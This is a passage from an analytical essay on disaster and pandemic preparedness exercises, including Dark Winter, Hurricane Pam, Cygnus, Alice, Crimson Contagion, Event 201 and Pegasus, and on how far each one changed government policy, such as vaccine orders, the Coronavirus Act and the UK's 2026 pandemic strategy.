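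According to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, John Hamre, who ran the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had the idea for the exercise. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, doctors at a biodefence centre that Henderson had founded at Johns Hopkins University, wrote it with two specialists from ANSER, a non-profit research company. They wanted to shock influential people, and O'Toole later told Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine, that Dark Winter had "succeeded magnificently". The Hopkins centre's successor ran Event 201, a pandemic exercise, in 2019.

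### Three meetings

Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, played the president. David Gergen, who had run the White House's response to *The Day After*, played his national security adviser. James Woolsey played the director of the CIA, a job he had once held, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Five journalists played the press. One was Judith Miller, who had reported on President Clinton's reaction to *The Cobra Event*.

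*Dark Winter* (2001), a script by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, opens on 9 December 2002. The council has met to discuss Iraqi troops near the border with Kuwait when Gergen shows a clip from a local television station about a mystery illness in Oklahoma City. Doctors have confirmed 20 cases of smallpox there and suspect 30 more in Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. The country has 12 million doses of vaccine for about 280 million people. O'Toole, playing a health official, offered three ways to distribute them, and the players chose the one that would use the fewest doses, vaccinating only patients' contacts and essential staff.

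At the second meeting, set six days later, the players learned that 2,000 people in 15 states had caught smallpox and 300 had died. Only 1.25 million doses of vaccine remained. The briefers said political pressure had forced the government to send a million doses to each of the three original states and half a million to each of twelve others. The governor of Texas had closed the border with Oklahoma. When Keating objected to putting state troops under federal command, the attorney general replied that "this question got settled at Appomattox", where the main Confederate army surrendered in 1865.

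By the third meeting, on 22 December, there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 people had died. The vaccine had run out, and no more would be available for at least four weeks. An Iraqi defector blamed his own government for the attack. Then anonymous letters arrived threatening further attacks unless American forces left Saudi Arabia and the Persian Gulf, and the exercise ended.

O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby wrote in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* (2002) that, as far as possible, the players' decisions affected the outcome. But the sociologist Andrew Lakoff concluded in *Unprepared* (2017) that no decision could have averted disaster. The vaccine shortage supports Lakoff's conclusion, because the players chose the available policy that used the least vaccine and almost all the doses were still gone within a week. Dark Winter was therefore less suited to comparing vaccination policies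 than to persuading people that the country needed more vaccine.

### How one number produced three million cases

The last briefing included a forecast that the 3,000 cases caused by the attack itself would lead to 30,000 more, then 300,000, then 3 million by 6 February, with a million deaths. The speaker's notes describe the numbers as "highly speculative".

The forecast depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, which the designers set at 10. Starting from 3,000 cases, each generation's new cases equal the previous generation's multiplied by this number. Halving the reproduction number would therefore cut new cases three generations later to an eighth.

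| People infected by each case | Infected in the attack | First further generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 375,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |

Most published estimates of how many people a smallpox patient infects were well below 10. A 1999 report from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, said that a patient seldom infected as many as five others, even in winter and spring. A few months after Dark Winter, Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) used a figure of three in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*. Most of them worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues (2006), in *Transmission patterns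 of smallpox*, reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War and found a median of two for the first generation, with a range from 0 to 38. The players in Dark Winter, however, were given a slide that said a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others.

The designers had looked at 34 European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973 and modelled theirs on one in Yugoslavia in 1972. Lakoff writes that they chose it because its transmission rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because that rate was the most likely. Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, shows how unusual the Yugoslav outbreak was. A pilgrim returning from Mecca infected about 11 people, although none of the 37 passengers on his bus or the 21 members of his household caught the disease. Most of the about 174 cases were in Kosovo, a poor province with few clinics, where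 up to 30 per cent of villagers had never been vaccinated. Barrett accepts that planners should consider a bad case, but argues that the players should also have heard why this one was so bad.

Michael Lane, who had directed the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, objected to the assumptions about the infection rate and isolation. In Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, he said that patients rarely infected more than two or three people and became infectious only when they had symptoms, by which time most felt too ill to leave their beds. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate them effectively.

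The designers' main defence was that smallpox had never broken out in a population as crowded, mobile and unvaccinated as that of the modern United States. This is a reasonable argument for assuming a transmission rate above the historical average. *Smallpox Models as Policy Tools* (2004), by a group of disease modellers, notes that the surviving data come from efforts to treat, slow and eventually eradicate the disease. An unnoticed outbreak could spread faster than those data suggest.

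A rate of 10 for every generation is much harder to defend. By the second meeting in the script, officials have closed schools across the country and shoppers have deserted the malls, but in the forecast each patient still infects ten people into February. In Meltzer and colleagues' model, quarantine alone could stop an outbreak if officials removed at least half of the people with obvious symptoms each day. O'Toole's team seems to have accepted some of the criticism. For Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise about smallpox attacks on several countries, it used a rate of three, which Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* called relatively conservative.

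The vaccine shortage, however, did not depend on the rate of 10. Meltzer and colleagues found that in 14 past outbreaks, health workers had vaccinated a median of 2,155 people per case. At that rate, the 3,000 people infected in the attack would have required about 6.5 million doses. If each of them had infected only two others, those new cases would have required another 13 million. The past figures range from 9 people per case to more than 100,000, so this is only a rough check. But it suggests that 12 million doses were too few for an attack of that size, whether or not a million people were likely to die.

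### Acting on a threat nobody could measure

Henderson and his colleagues had been arguing for more vaccine since the late 1990s, with limited success. Lakoff explains that they could only describe what would happen if somebody attacked. Defence officials were not used to thinking of disease as a security problem. Many doubted that an attack was likely enough to deserve money that could go towards missiles or computer networks, and the advocates could not prove them wrong. At a meeting in 1999, government biodefence experts unanimously made smallpox their first priority, but Henderson told them that "the likelihood of an attack is small".

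Lakoff offers the most useful explanation of Dark Winter's appeal. In his account, the exercise turns a danger that nobody can measure into a list of needs that a department can budget for, such as more vaccine, faster case reporting and a rule about who can order a quarantine. The script begins after the attack, so the players never have to decide whether one is likely, and they spend two days finding out what the country lacks. The designers had identified most of these needs beforehand and wrote the script to lead the players to them.

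Lakoff traces Dark Winter to RAND's Cold War political games, which had an enemy team whose intentions the players had to work out. In Dark Winter the only opponent was the disease, so the players focused on their own government's weaknesses. This also made the result easier to act on, because officials convinced by Dark Winter could buy vaccine. Officials who believed the SIGMA games' forecast about Vietnam still had no acceptable alternative to bombing.

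The organisers also made a video from the invented news reports. Before showing it to a congressional committee, Hamre warned the chairman that it was "not pleasant". The chairman said afterwards that he felt as if he had been in the middle of a film. He said he had asked his staff how the government finally got the outbreak under control, and they had told him that it had not.

Leaving out the likelihood of an attack does little harm when the precaution is cheap and safe. A government can reasonably store vaccine without knowing whether it will need it. But vaccinating people will injure some of them even if no attack comes, so officials need at least a rough idea of the odds of an attack, which Dark Winter could not provide.

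### How the video reached Cheney

On 23 July 2001 Nunn told a House hearing that Dark Winter was only a test, but that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency". Keating told Congress he was astonished by how badly prepared the country was. Little seems to have changed over the next seven weeks.

After the attacks of 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, showed him the Dark Winter video. Cheney then insisted that the rest of the real National Security Council receive a briefing on the subject on 20 September, according to an extract from Jane Mayer's book *The Dark Side* on the website of the radio station WFAE (2008). Larsen, one of the designers from ANSER, also briefed Cheney at the White House. He brought a vial of harmless powder that looked much like weapons-grade anthrax, and no security officer asked him about it.

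The Clinton administration ordered 40 million doses of new smallpox vaccine in 2000, for delivery in 2004, and one of the exercise's slides mentioned the contract. Pitt Med, a magazine published by the university O'Toole had recently joined, reports that the government ordered new vaccine within a week of Cheney's briefing, which makes the exercise sound more decisive than it was. NNBW's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism*, a news report from October 2001, says that the Bush administration had just brought delivery of the 2000 order forward to 2002. It probably did so shortly before doctors diagnosed the first victim of the anthrax letters on 4 October.

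The anthrax letters that followed were a real biological attack. On 18 October a White House sensor gave a false alarm, and Cheney believed he had received a lethal dose of anthrax, according to Mayer's book as reported in ABC News' *Cheney Thought He Had Lethal Anthrax Dose* (2008). In November the government ordered another 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine. The health department's budget for bioterrorism rose from $305 million in 2001 to almost $3 billion in 2002.

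Congress would certainly have spent far more on biodefence after the anthrax letters even without Dark Winter. The exercise better explains why so much attention went to smallpox. The September hijackers had used aircraft, and anthrax doesn't spread from person to person and responds to antibiotics, so neither attack pointed to smallpox. Experts had worried about the disease for years, but Dark Winter gave Cheney a vivid picture of an outbreak when he was most ready to believe one could happen. It probably helped to speed up the first order and may have encouraged the second. No published memo confirms this, and the evidence comes mainly from journalists' interviews and the organisers' own accounts.

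### From 20,000 volunteers to ten million

The government next had to decide whether to vaccinate people before any attack. In June 2001, the month of Dark Winter, its vaccine advisers had judged the risk of smallpox too low to justify vaccinating medical staff who might have to treat victims. In June 2002, after the anthrax letters, they recommended vaccinating only the teams that would deal with the first cases. Their chairman estimated that up to 20,000 people would be vaccinated.

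Within three weeks the *New York Times* reported that officials were planning for half a million. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), an independent committee's review, describes what happened next, although the committee found little information about how the most senior officials had reached their decisions. In October the advisers also accepted 500,000. They had first assumed that each area would send patients to a designated smallpox hospital, but hospitals did not want that role, so each of the country's roughly 5,100 acute-care hospitals would need a team of about 100. One adviser, Paul Offit, dissented and said his impression was that "the course was already set".

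President George W. Bush announced the plan on 13 December 2002. The armed forces would vaccinate troops, and the government would ask about 500,000 civilian health workers to volunteer. It would then offer the vaccine to as many as 10 million other health and emergency workers, and finally to members of the public who insisted on it. The advisers had supported vaccinating only the 500,000 health workers and had explicitly opposed offering the vaccine to the public.

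The approaching war with Iraq is the best explanation for the larger campaign. Officials suspected that Iraq had the virus. When a reporter asked Julie Gerberding, the CDC's director, why the number had grown so much since June, she said the government was "considering war on our enemies" and that the context had changed. No comparably direct evidence from the time links the figure of 500,000 to Dark Winter. The hospitals' objections are another explanation for the first stage, but not for the offer to ten million people.

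Dark Winter is hard to separate completely from the war because it had cast Iraq as the likely attacker, which Barrett thinks brought a political agenda into the exercise. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, referred to Dark Winter several times and cited it in a note to *War President*, a chapter of his memoir. Cheney reportedly wanted to vaccinate widely before any attack. But Henderson, whose centre had helped to design the exercise, opposed widespread vaccination because the vaccine was dangerous, so it was possible to believe in Dark Winter without supporting the campaign.

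The assumed infection rate also mattered to this argument. In *Public Health and National Security Planning*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Scardaville (2002) argued for voluntary public vaccination. He estimated that vaccinating everybody would kill about 300 people, and warned that even a local attack could kill a million or more, the same toll as in Dark Winter's forecast. Vaccination that prevented all those deaths would save lives on balance if the chance of an attack were above about 1 in 3,300. With a reproduction number of three, the attack in the exercise would kill about 36,000 people over the same period, and the chance would have to be above 1 in 120. This comparison is crude, but it shows how a number chosen for dramatic effect could make a weak case for vaccination look strong.

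### The campaign stalls

The civilian campaign began on 24 January 2003. Officials had talked of finishing the first stage in about 30 days. By the end of the year fewer than 40,000 people had volunteered, about 8 per cent of the target. The armed forces, which could order people to take part, had vaccinated more than 450,000 people by the middle of the year.

Health workers knew that the vaccine could injure them, but nobody could tell them how likely an attack was. Surveys and interviews in the National Academies' 2005 review found that this contrast between a known risk and an unknown one influenced decisions about whether to get vaccinated. Many workers also suspected that the campaign was meant more to justify the war than to protect public health. Congress did not provide for compensation for vaccine injuries until April, three months after vaccinations began.

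In March doctors began to report heart problems. They eventually identified about 20 probable or suspected cases of inflammation of the heart or the sac around it among civilian volunteers, and more in the armed forces. Some volunteers also had heart attacks, and two died, although investigators could not show that the vaccine had caused the attacks. The CDC told people with known heart disease not to get the vaccine. By then American troops were in Iraq. Nobody had used smallpox against them, and inspectors never found stocks of the virus there.

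The Institute of Medicine's committee criticized how the government had made and explained its decision. Officials had told the public almost nothing about the threat except that no attack seemed imminent. The committee called the combination of known risks from the vaccine and a threat that nobody could measure "deeply problematic", and compared it with the 1976 American campaign against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It was also concerned that the CDC had not been free to speak with authority about the scientific reasons for the programme. State and local health departments had to pay for much of the work from money meant for general preparedness, until the government added $100 million.

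The stockpile has long outlasted the campaign. By 2003 the United States had about 300 million doses, enough for everyone in the country. In 2022 health officials used a newer, safer smallpox vaccine from the stockpile against a natural outbreak of mpox, a related disease. In 2024 a committee of the National Academies was still reviewing what the stockpile should contain.

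## Hurricane and pandemic exercises tested by real disasters, 2004 to 2026

Several disasters happened soon after officials had rehearsed them, and showed which of the faults found in the exercises remained. The forecast in Dark Winter has never been tested, because nobody has attacked the United States with smallpox.

| Exercise | Date | Real disaster | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Pam, Louisiana | July 2004 | Hurricane Katrina, August 2005 | 13 months |
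| Exercise Alice, England | February 2016 | COVID-19 reaches the UK, January 2020 | almost 4 years |
| Exercise Cygnus, UK | October 2016 | COVID-19 reaches the UK, January 2020 | 3 years 3 months |
| Crimson Contagion, US | January to August 2019 | COVID-19 reaches the US, January 2020 | 5 months |
| Event 201, New York | October 2019 | China reports the outbreak, December 2019 | 10 weeks |

### Hurricane Pam and Katrina

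Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees. In 1999 planners began asking for federal money to prepare for a hurricane that would flood the city, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) took almost five years to provide it. FEMA gave the contract to a consulting company, IEM, on 24 May 2004. IEM told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that its staff met officials within 18 hours of hearing about the award. The exercise took place in Baton Rouge that July.

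The scenario described in FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) is a hurricane with winds of 120 miles an hour that drops up to 20 inches of rain and pushes water over the levees. More than a million people leave, and the storm destroys at least 500,000 buildings. Planning papers from the exercise put the death toll above 60,000.

The organisers wanted the players to write a plan during the exercise. IEM explained the method in a presentation to EIIP (2005), an online forum for emergency managers. Officials from 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties), 30 state agencies and 15 federal ones heard what the storm had done, then split into rooms to work on separate problems, such as pumping water out of the city, search and rescue, and temporary housing.

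The five-day Hurricane Pam exercise was too short to finish the plan, and follow-up was slow. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, said "Money was not available to do the follow-up", according to a September 2005 Associated Press report quoted in SourceWatch's *"Hurricane Pam" simulation*. The plan was still a draft when Katrina came ashore on 29 August 2005. The hurricane flooded most of New Orleans and killed over 1,300 people across the region, according to the White House's review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina*.

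The evacuation by car went well. American City & County's *Lessons in Disaster* reports that about 1.3 million people got out in some 30 hours because the authorities turned every lane of the main roads outwards. Louisiana had first tried this method in 1998, years before Pam. When the state used it fully before Hurricane Ivan in September 2004, two months after Pam, drivers sat in a 15-hour traffic jam. That real failure, rather than the exercise, led officials to redesign the system.

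Tens of thousands of people stayed behind, many because they had no car. The Hurricane Pam exercise had not prepared officials for this, because participants planned mainly for what would happen after the storm. Rescue crews and doctors used parts of the draft plan, including the arrangements for moving people from rooftops to dry ground and then to treatment centres. But buses to take survivors out of the city arrived days late.

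Pam's flood scenario was also slightly wrong. The web essay *Hurricane Pam Exercise* points out that neither Pam nor an earlier exercise in 2000 included levee failures. In Pam the water went over the top, whereas in Katrina several floodwalls collapsed before the water reached the top. The difference mattered little for rescues by boat, but it mattered a great deal for deciding whether to inspect the floodwalls, which Pam gave nobody a reason to do.

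At a Senate hearing on the Hurricane Pam exercise in January 2006, the chair spoke of lessons that "with such terrible consequences went unlearned" (US Senate, *Senate Hearing 109-403*). That criticism is fair about the buses, but FEMA and Louisiana had only thirteen months between the exercise and Katrina to act on the lessons, and they had spent the five years before the exercise waiting for the money to start.

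### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, over three years before Covid-19 reached the UK, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of how the country would cope with an influenza pandemic. They came from 13 government departments, the health services, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, the groups in which councils and emergency services plan together. The exercise began in the seventh week of an imagined pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 deaths. Participants held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

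The fullest account of Cygnus and its aftermath is in the *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, care services and mortuaries could not expand enough. Staff relied on their memories of the mild swine flu of 2009 instead of reading the plans. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would need a great deal of support to take them. The organisers concluded that the UK's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

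This reached ministers who could act on it. In February 2017 a committee of ministers under the prime minister, Theresa May, discussed pandemics. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the conclusion that the plans were inadequate, but the ministers sensibly agreed to consider whether asking non-essential workers to stay at home would slow the virus, to look at more radical ways to stop it spreading, and to plan for several kinds of pandemic.

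The next month the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work. Its work plan included none of the ministers' three points. That August a senior official warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough staff. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when officials were busy preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. The committee of ministers never met again. In June 2020, months into the real pandemic, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete across the UK.

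Some of the unfinished work concerned social care. In spring 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients into care homes within a month, many without a COVID-19 test. Exercise Cygnus had revealed this problem more than three years earlier.

The preparations for leaving the European Union could be an innocent reason for the delay, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline anyway. Ministers involved also argued that these preparations had made the government "match fit", because it had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about its supply chains. Some of this probably helped in 2020.

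Cygnus did lead to one improvement that officials used, a draft law for an influenza pandemic. The draft was part of the board's work plan and was finished before COVID-19 arrived. It became the first framework for the Coronavirus Act 2020, although the UK government (2026) concedes that it did not contain all the powers ministers turned out to need. The documents link Cygnus to the act more clearly than they link Dark Winter to the vaccine orders. The bill was also one of the cheaper items in the work plan, since it took a few lawyers to write rather than the years of spending needed to expand social care.

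### The wrong disease

The UK had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. Exercise Alice, held in London in February 2016, concerned Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly disease that spreads less easily than influenza. In the scenario, three patients enter hospital, and the outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. The players asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before. They discussed isolating people in hotels and whether isolation should be compulsory.

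They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to assign each action to somebody but did not. It never produced the briefing paper or finished the work on quarantine. The organisation that represents English and Welsh councils first heard of Exercise Alice through the Inquiry, in autumn 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

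South Korea had a real MERS outbreak in 2015, which evidently moved its government to prepare more than discussing that outbreak moved Britain's. The outbreak killed 38 people and put about 17,000 in quarantine. Afterwards South Korea added hospital isolation capacity and built a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. It detected its first COVID-19 cases in January 2020 and traced their contacts fast. British officials had reached similar conclusions about what such an outbreak required, but did very little.

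Exercises can help a government that has already been through a real crisis. Reuters reported in March 2020 that South Korean disease specialists had held a tabletop exercise on 17 December 2019 about a family who return from China with an unexplained pneumonia. They worked out how to identify an unfamiliar coronavirus, and their agency used the method on its first suspected patients a few weeks later.

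British planners had decided that only influenza could cause a pandemic on the largest scale. The 2019 national risk assessment allowed for 820,000 deaths from influenza. Its reasonable worst case for any other new infectious disease was 2,000 people ill and 200 dead. Officials had taken these last two figures from the 2002–2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), even though their own expert committee had warned that nobody could estimate the likelihood or impact of the next outbreak.

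Because of this choice, no exercise in any part of the UK covered a new disease spreading as widely as influenza, and nobody rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Cygnus started in week seven of its imagined pandemic, too late for players to try to stop the disease. The planners had assumed that half the country would fall ill whatever the government did, and they prepared to look after the sick and bury the dead. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, called this a failure of doctrine.

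The Inquiry called it a "fundamental error" to leave out a more infectious relative of SARS and MERS. Such a virus was an obvious possibility, since both were coronaviruses that had appeared within the previous twenty years. There were reasons to concentrate on influenza. Experts across the West considered it the greatest risk, and the Inquiry agrees that it still is. The official who ran civil emergency planning also said her staff could not have managed several pandemic scenarios.

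It also concluded that the UK would have been far better prepared in 2020 if officials had carried out the lessons of past exercises. This is more convincing for Alice than for Cygnus, because a government that had completed all 22 lessons of Cygnus would have had more beds and better care plans but no system for mass testing. In June 2003, during the SARS outbreak, officials in an exercise called Shipshape had already noted the importance of contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and a strategy for care homes. Players in later exercises found much the same faults over the next thirteen years.

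### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion as a series of events between January and August 2019. Slides from the City of Chicago (2019) list two tabletop exercises and a seminar that included the National Security Council, followed by an exercise from 13 to 16 August. IEM, the company behind Hurricane Pam, supplied the invented case data. Its *Pandemic Data for HHS’s Crimson Contagion Exercise* describes the August exercise, in which 12 states took part, as the department's largest functional exercise to date.

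The disease was again influenza, a strain called H7N9 that tourists carried out of China. The exercise began 47 days after the first American case, in Chicago. The simulated outbreak infected 110 million Americans, put 7.7 million in hospital and killed 586,000, according to *Crimson Contagion*, a summary of the department's draft findings. COVID-19 later killed more than a million Americans.

Officials found that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had too little money to respond to a severe pandemic and struggled to give out accurate information, and that federal agencies did not know who was in charge of what. In October 2019, they marked HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) "for official use only". The final version, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), is dated January 2020, the month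 doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19.

According to HuffPost, the *New York Times* obtained the draft in March 2020 and reported that the Trump administration had done little about it. The White House said it had responded with an executive order on influenza vaccines, which the president signed in September 2019. Even if the exercise prompted the order, better influenza vaccines would not protect people against a coronavirus.

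It is hard to blame anyone for not fixing a funding shortage in five months, since Congress normally takes longer than that to pass a budget. The confusion over who was in charge is easier to fault because settling it would have required almost no money, but only the White House could have done so. Government Technology's *COVID-19*, an emergency-management blog, complained that the president had not taken part. Presidents rarely do, and the National Security Council had joined the May seminar. Still, officials below the president could describe the dispute over roles but could not end it.

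Few of the problems that Crimson Contagion found were new. Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, which reproduces the newspaper's investigation, reports that an earlier White House review of the 2014 Ebola outbreak had found faults in measuring how fast the virus was spreading. Money that Congress approved during that outbreak helped pay for the office that later ran Crimson Contagion, whose findings went unheeded until the next real epidemic.

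### Event 201

Event 201 is by far the best known of these exercises and had the least chance to change anything. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held it in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Fifteen people from business, government and public health played members of an emergency board advising the world on a pandemic. They included George Gao, the head of China's disease control centre, and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA.

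CAPS, the invented disease, was caused by a coronavirus that resembled SARS but spread more easily. It started on pig farms in Brazil, according to Pearce (2019) in *Pandemic simulation exercise spotlights massive preparedness gap*. Diplomatic Courier's *A Global Health Crisis in Four Parts* lists the four problems the players discussed: medical supplies, trade and travel, the economy, and communication with the public. In the script, CAPS killed 65 million people in eighteen months and would keep spreading until there was a vaccine or 80 to 90 per cent of the world's population had been exposed to the virus.

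Eric Toner, who led the design, called such exercises "primarily educational tools" in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins Initiative Hopes to Better Prepare for Pandemics*, and said he wanted leaders to see that a pandemic could disrupt a country as badly as a national security crisis. On 17 January 2020, six days before China locked down Wuhan, the three hosts published seven recommendations, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) presented as a joint call for public and private cooperation. The hosts wanted governments to plan with companies before a pandemic, build up international stocks of medical supplies, pay for more vaccine development and manufacturing, and do more to counter false information.

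No government could have carried out such a list in that time, and there is no record of one that tried. Governments did spend heavily on vaccines in 2020, but in response to a real pandemic. The hosts' recommendation that countries keep travel and trade going during a severe pandemic also looks doubtful in hindsight, since evidence to the British inquiry credited early travel restrictions with helping Taiwan to limit the spread of COVID-19. The hosts were right that closing borders does economic damage, but they seem to have underrated the benefit of closing them early.

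### Claims that the pandemic was planned

By late January 2020 people were asking the organisers whether they had predicted the outbreak in China. Some social media posts claimed that the Gates Foundation had forecast 65 million deaths from the real virus, and others that the hosts had planned the pandemic or released the virus. People making these claims could point to real details of the exercise. It featured a new coronavirus, a billionaire's foundation had helped to run it, a senior Chinese official had taken part, and anyone could watch the recordings online.

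The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security replied on 24 January 2020 in its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise*. It said that the exercise had used a fictional coronavirus pandemic to show the difficulties that a severe pandemic would probably cause, and that the organisers had "explicitly stated that it was not a prediction". The centre added that it was not forecasting 65 million deaths from the new virus, which differed from the one in its model.

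The timing of the exercises held shortly before COVID-19 is less surprising than it looks. Designers had reason to choose coronaviruses because SARS and MERS had already caused deadly outbreaks. In the year before COVID-19, officials in the United States and South Korea and the team at Johns Hopkins all simulated a new respiratory disease. When organisations hold exercises that often, almost any real pandemic will begin shortly after one of them. People remember the exercise that matched COVID-19 and forget Crimson Contagion, whose simulated outbreak started in China but involved influenza. People plotting a pandemic would also be unlikely to rehearse it on camera.

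The claims harmed the organisers. A public exercise can reach far more people than a private one like Alice, but those who first see it after the disaster can think the organisers were admitting responsibility for the disaster when they were warning about it.

### Do exercises mainly reassure people?

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke offered an explanation for unused plans. He argued that organisations often write plans for disasters they cannot realistically control, and he called these plans "fantasy documents". His examples include the oil industry's plan for cleaning up a huge spill in Alaska, American plans for moving city dwellers to the countryside before a nuclear war, and a plan for evacuating Long Island after a nuclear power plant accident.

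Clarke did not mean that the planners were lying. People who have dealt with many similar events, such as house fires, know what works and can write useful instructions. Without such experience, they tend to compare the unknown disaster with something familiar and assume the same methods will work. They treat a nuclear evacuation as a larger version of leaving town before a hurricane. The resulting plan signals to regulators and the public that experts have the danger under control, and that may be its main use.

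Much of this was true of Britain before 2020. Planners treated every pandemic as a version of influenza. For years official risk assessments referred to a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan, never received it and doubted that it had existed. Hancock said that when he heard about Cygnus and the readiness board, he was "reassured that essentially everything was in hand". The Inquiry concluded that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves".

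But the players in Cygnus said plainly that the country was not ready. The reassurance came later, from a board that was supposed to deal with their findings. An exercise can therefore expose a fantasy document, as long as somebody who did not take part reads the result and asks what has happened since. Clarke's argument also fits Hurricane Pam poorly, because Louisiana had real experience of hurricanes and its road evacuation improved after each storm.

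Defenders of exercises reply that a list of completed recommendations doesn't capture much of their value. People who have spent three days together know whom to ring and have practised working under pressure, even if nobody changes the written plan. Baroness Anderson, a British government minister, made this argument in a Lords debate in January 2026, saying that exercises were about having "the right relationships, as well as the right structures" (Hansard, 2026). She added that a basic problem during COVID-19 was that officials had not known one another.

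In 2017, Skryabina and colleagues reviewed studies of health emergency exercises and found that participants usually came away with more knowledge and confidence. However, most of the studies relied on what participants said about themselves soon after an exercise, and very few could check how they performed in a real emergency. Skryabina's team later questioned health staff who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing. Those who had taken part in an exercise beforehand felt better prepared, but they may also have been the staff whose jobs already involved emergencies, which would make the exercise look more useful than it was.

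After-action reports could provide better evidence, but according to a National Academies paper, the United States has no standard method for writing them, and worries about legal liability make people less frank. Congress's auditors at GAO found in *Biodefense* (2021) that both past exercises and the response to COVID-19 had revealed room for improvement, and they wanted federal agencies to follow up on such findings together.

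Contacts and skills are real benefits, but they don't last long unless people use them. Staff change jobs, and the Inquiry named the loss of institutional memory as one cause of Britain's failure. Good relationships also can't replace resources a country lacks, such as the laboratories needed for testing.

### Exercise Pegasus and the WHO's Polaris

The Inquiry recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge the design. It also recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six, so that Parliament and the public could see what remained undone.

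The government responded with Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Players met on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025 to deal in turn with a disease's emergence, attempts to contain it and efforts to limit the damage. The disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). Enterovirus infections are usually mild but can cause meningitis or paralysis. Planners deliberately chose a disease unlike those in previous pandemics.

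Pegasus avoided several faults of Cygnus. It began with the first signs of the disease, so players could try to stop it. About 6,000 professionals took part in each phase, and the organisers also consulted 2,000 members of the public through surveys and focus groups. In the same Lords debate, Baroness Finn reasonably objected that three days with weeks of rest in between could not reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. The minister accepted that there were limits to how realistic exercises could be.

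On 25 March 2026 the UK government published its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, which replaced its 2011 influenza plan and drew on early findings from Pegasus. Players had found that decision-making roles were still unclear, particularly for local bodies, and that departments needed to agree which workers should get protective equipment first. The government promised to revise its central plan to address both problems. It will also draft a law, due by March 2027, that covers every route by which a disease can spread. It has set aside about £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period.

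Most of this would probably have happened without Pegasus, because the Inquiry had already asked for a new strategy and more than 200,000 people in the UK had died in a real pandemic. The exercise more plausibly shaped details such as the rules on protective equipment. Funding for local work is less certain. Lord Scriven told the Lords that local resilience forums now understood their roles better but could not afford to keep the staff they had trained for Pegasus. The minister hoped that funding questions would be settled later.

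The government is also slow to publish. It planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026 and promised the full report for the winter, more than a year after the live phases ended. The report had not appeared by early December. The extra phase partly explains the wait, but a fault that players found in September 2025 is no less urgent because another phase remains. The Cabinet Office does now run a public dashboard, introduced in its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), that shows its progress on the Inquiry's recommendations. People outside government had no such way to follow the 22 lessons of Cygnus.

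In April 2025 the World Health Organization tested international cooperation in Exercise Polaris, in which health officials from more than 15 countries spent two days responding to an invented virus. They practised sharing information and sending emergency staff across borders under a new international framework for health workers. Participants were rehearsing arrangements they already supported, so the exercise could build the contacts that defenders of exercises value but could not show whether governments would still share staff and supplies when their own hospitals were full.

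## Simulations that led to binding rules, 2008 to 2026

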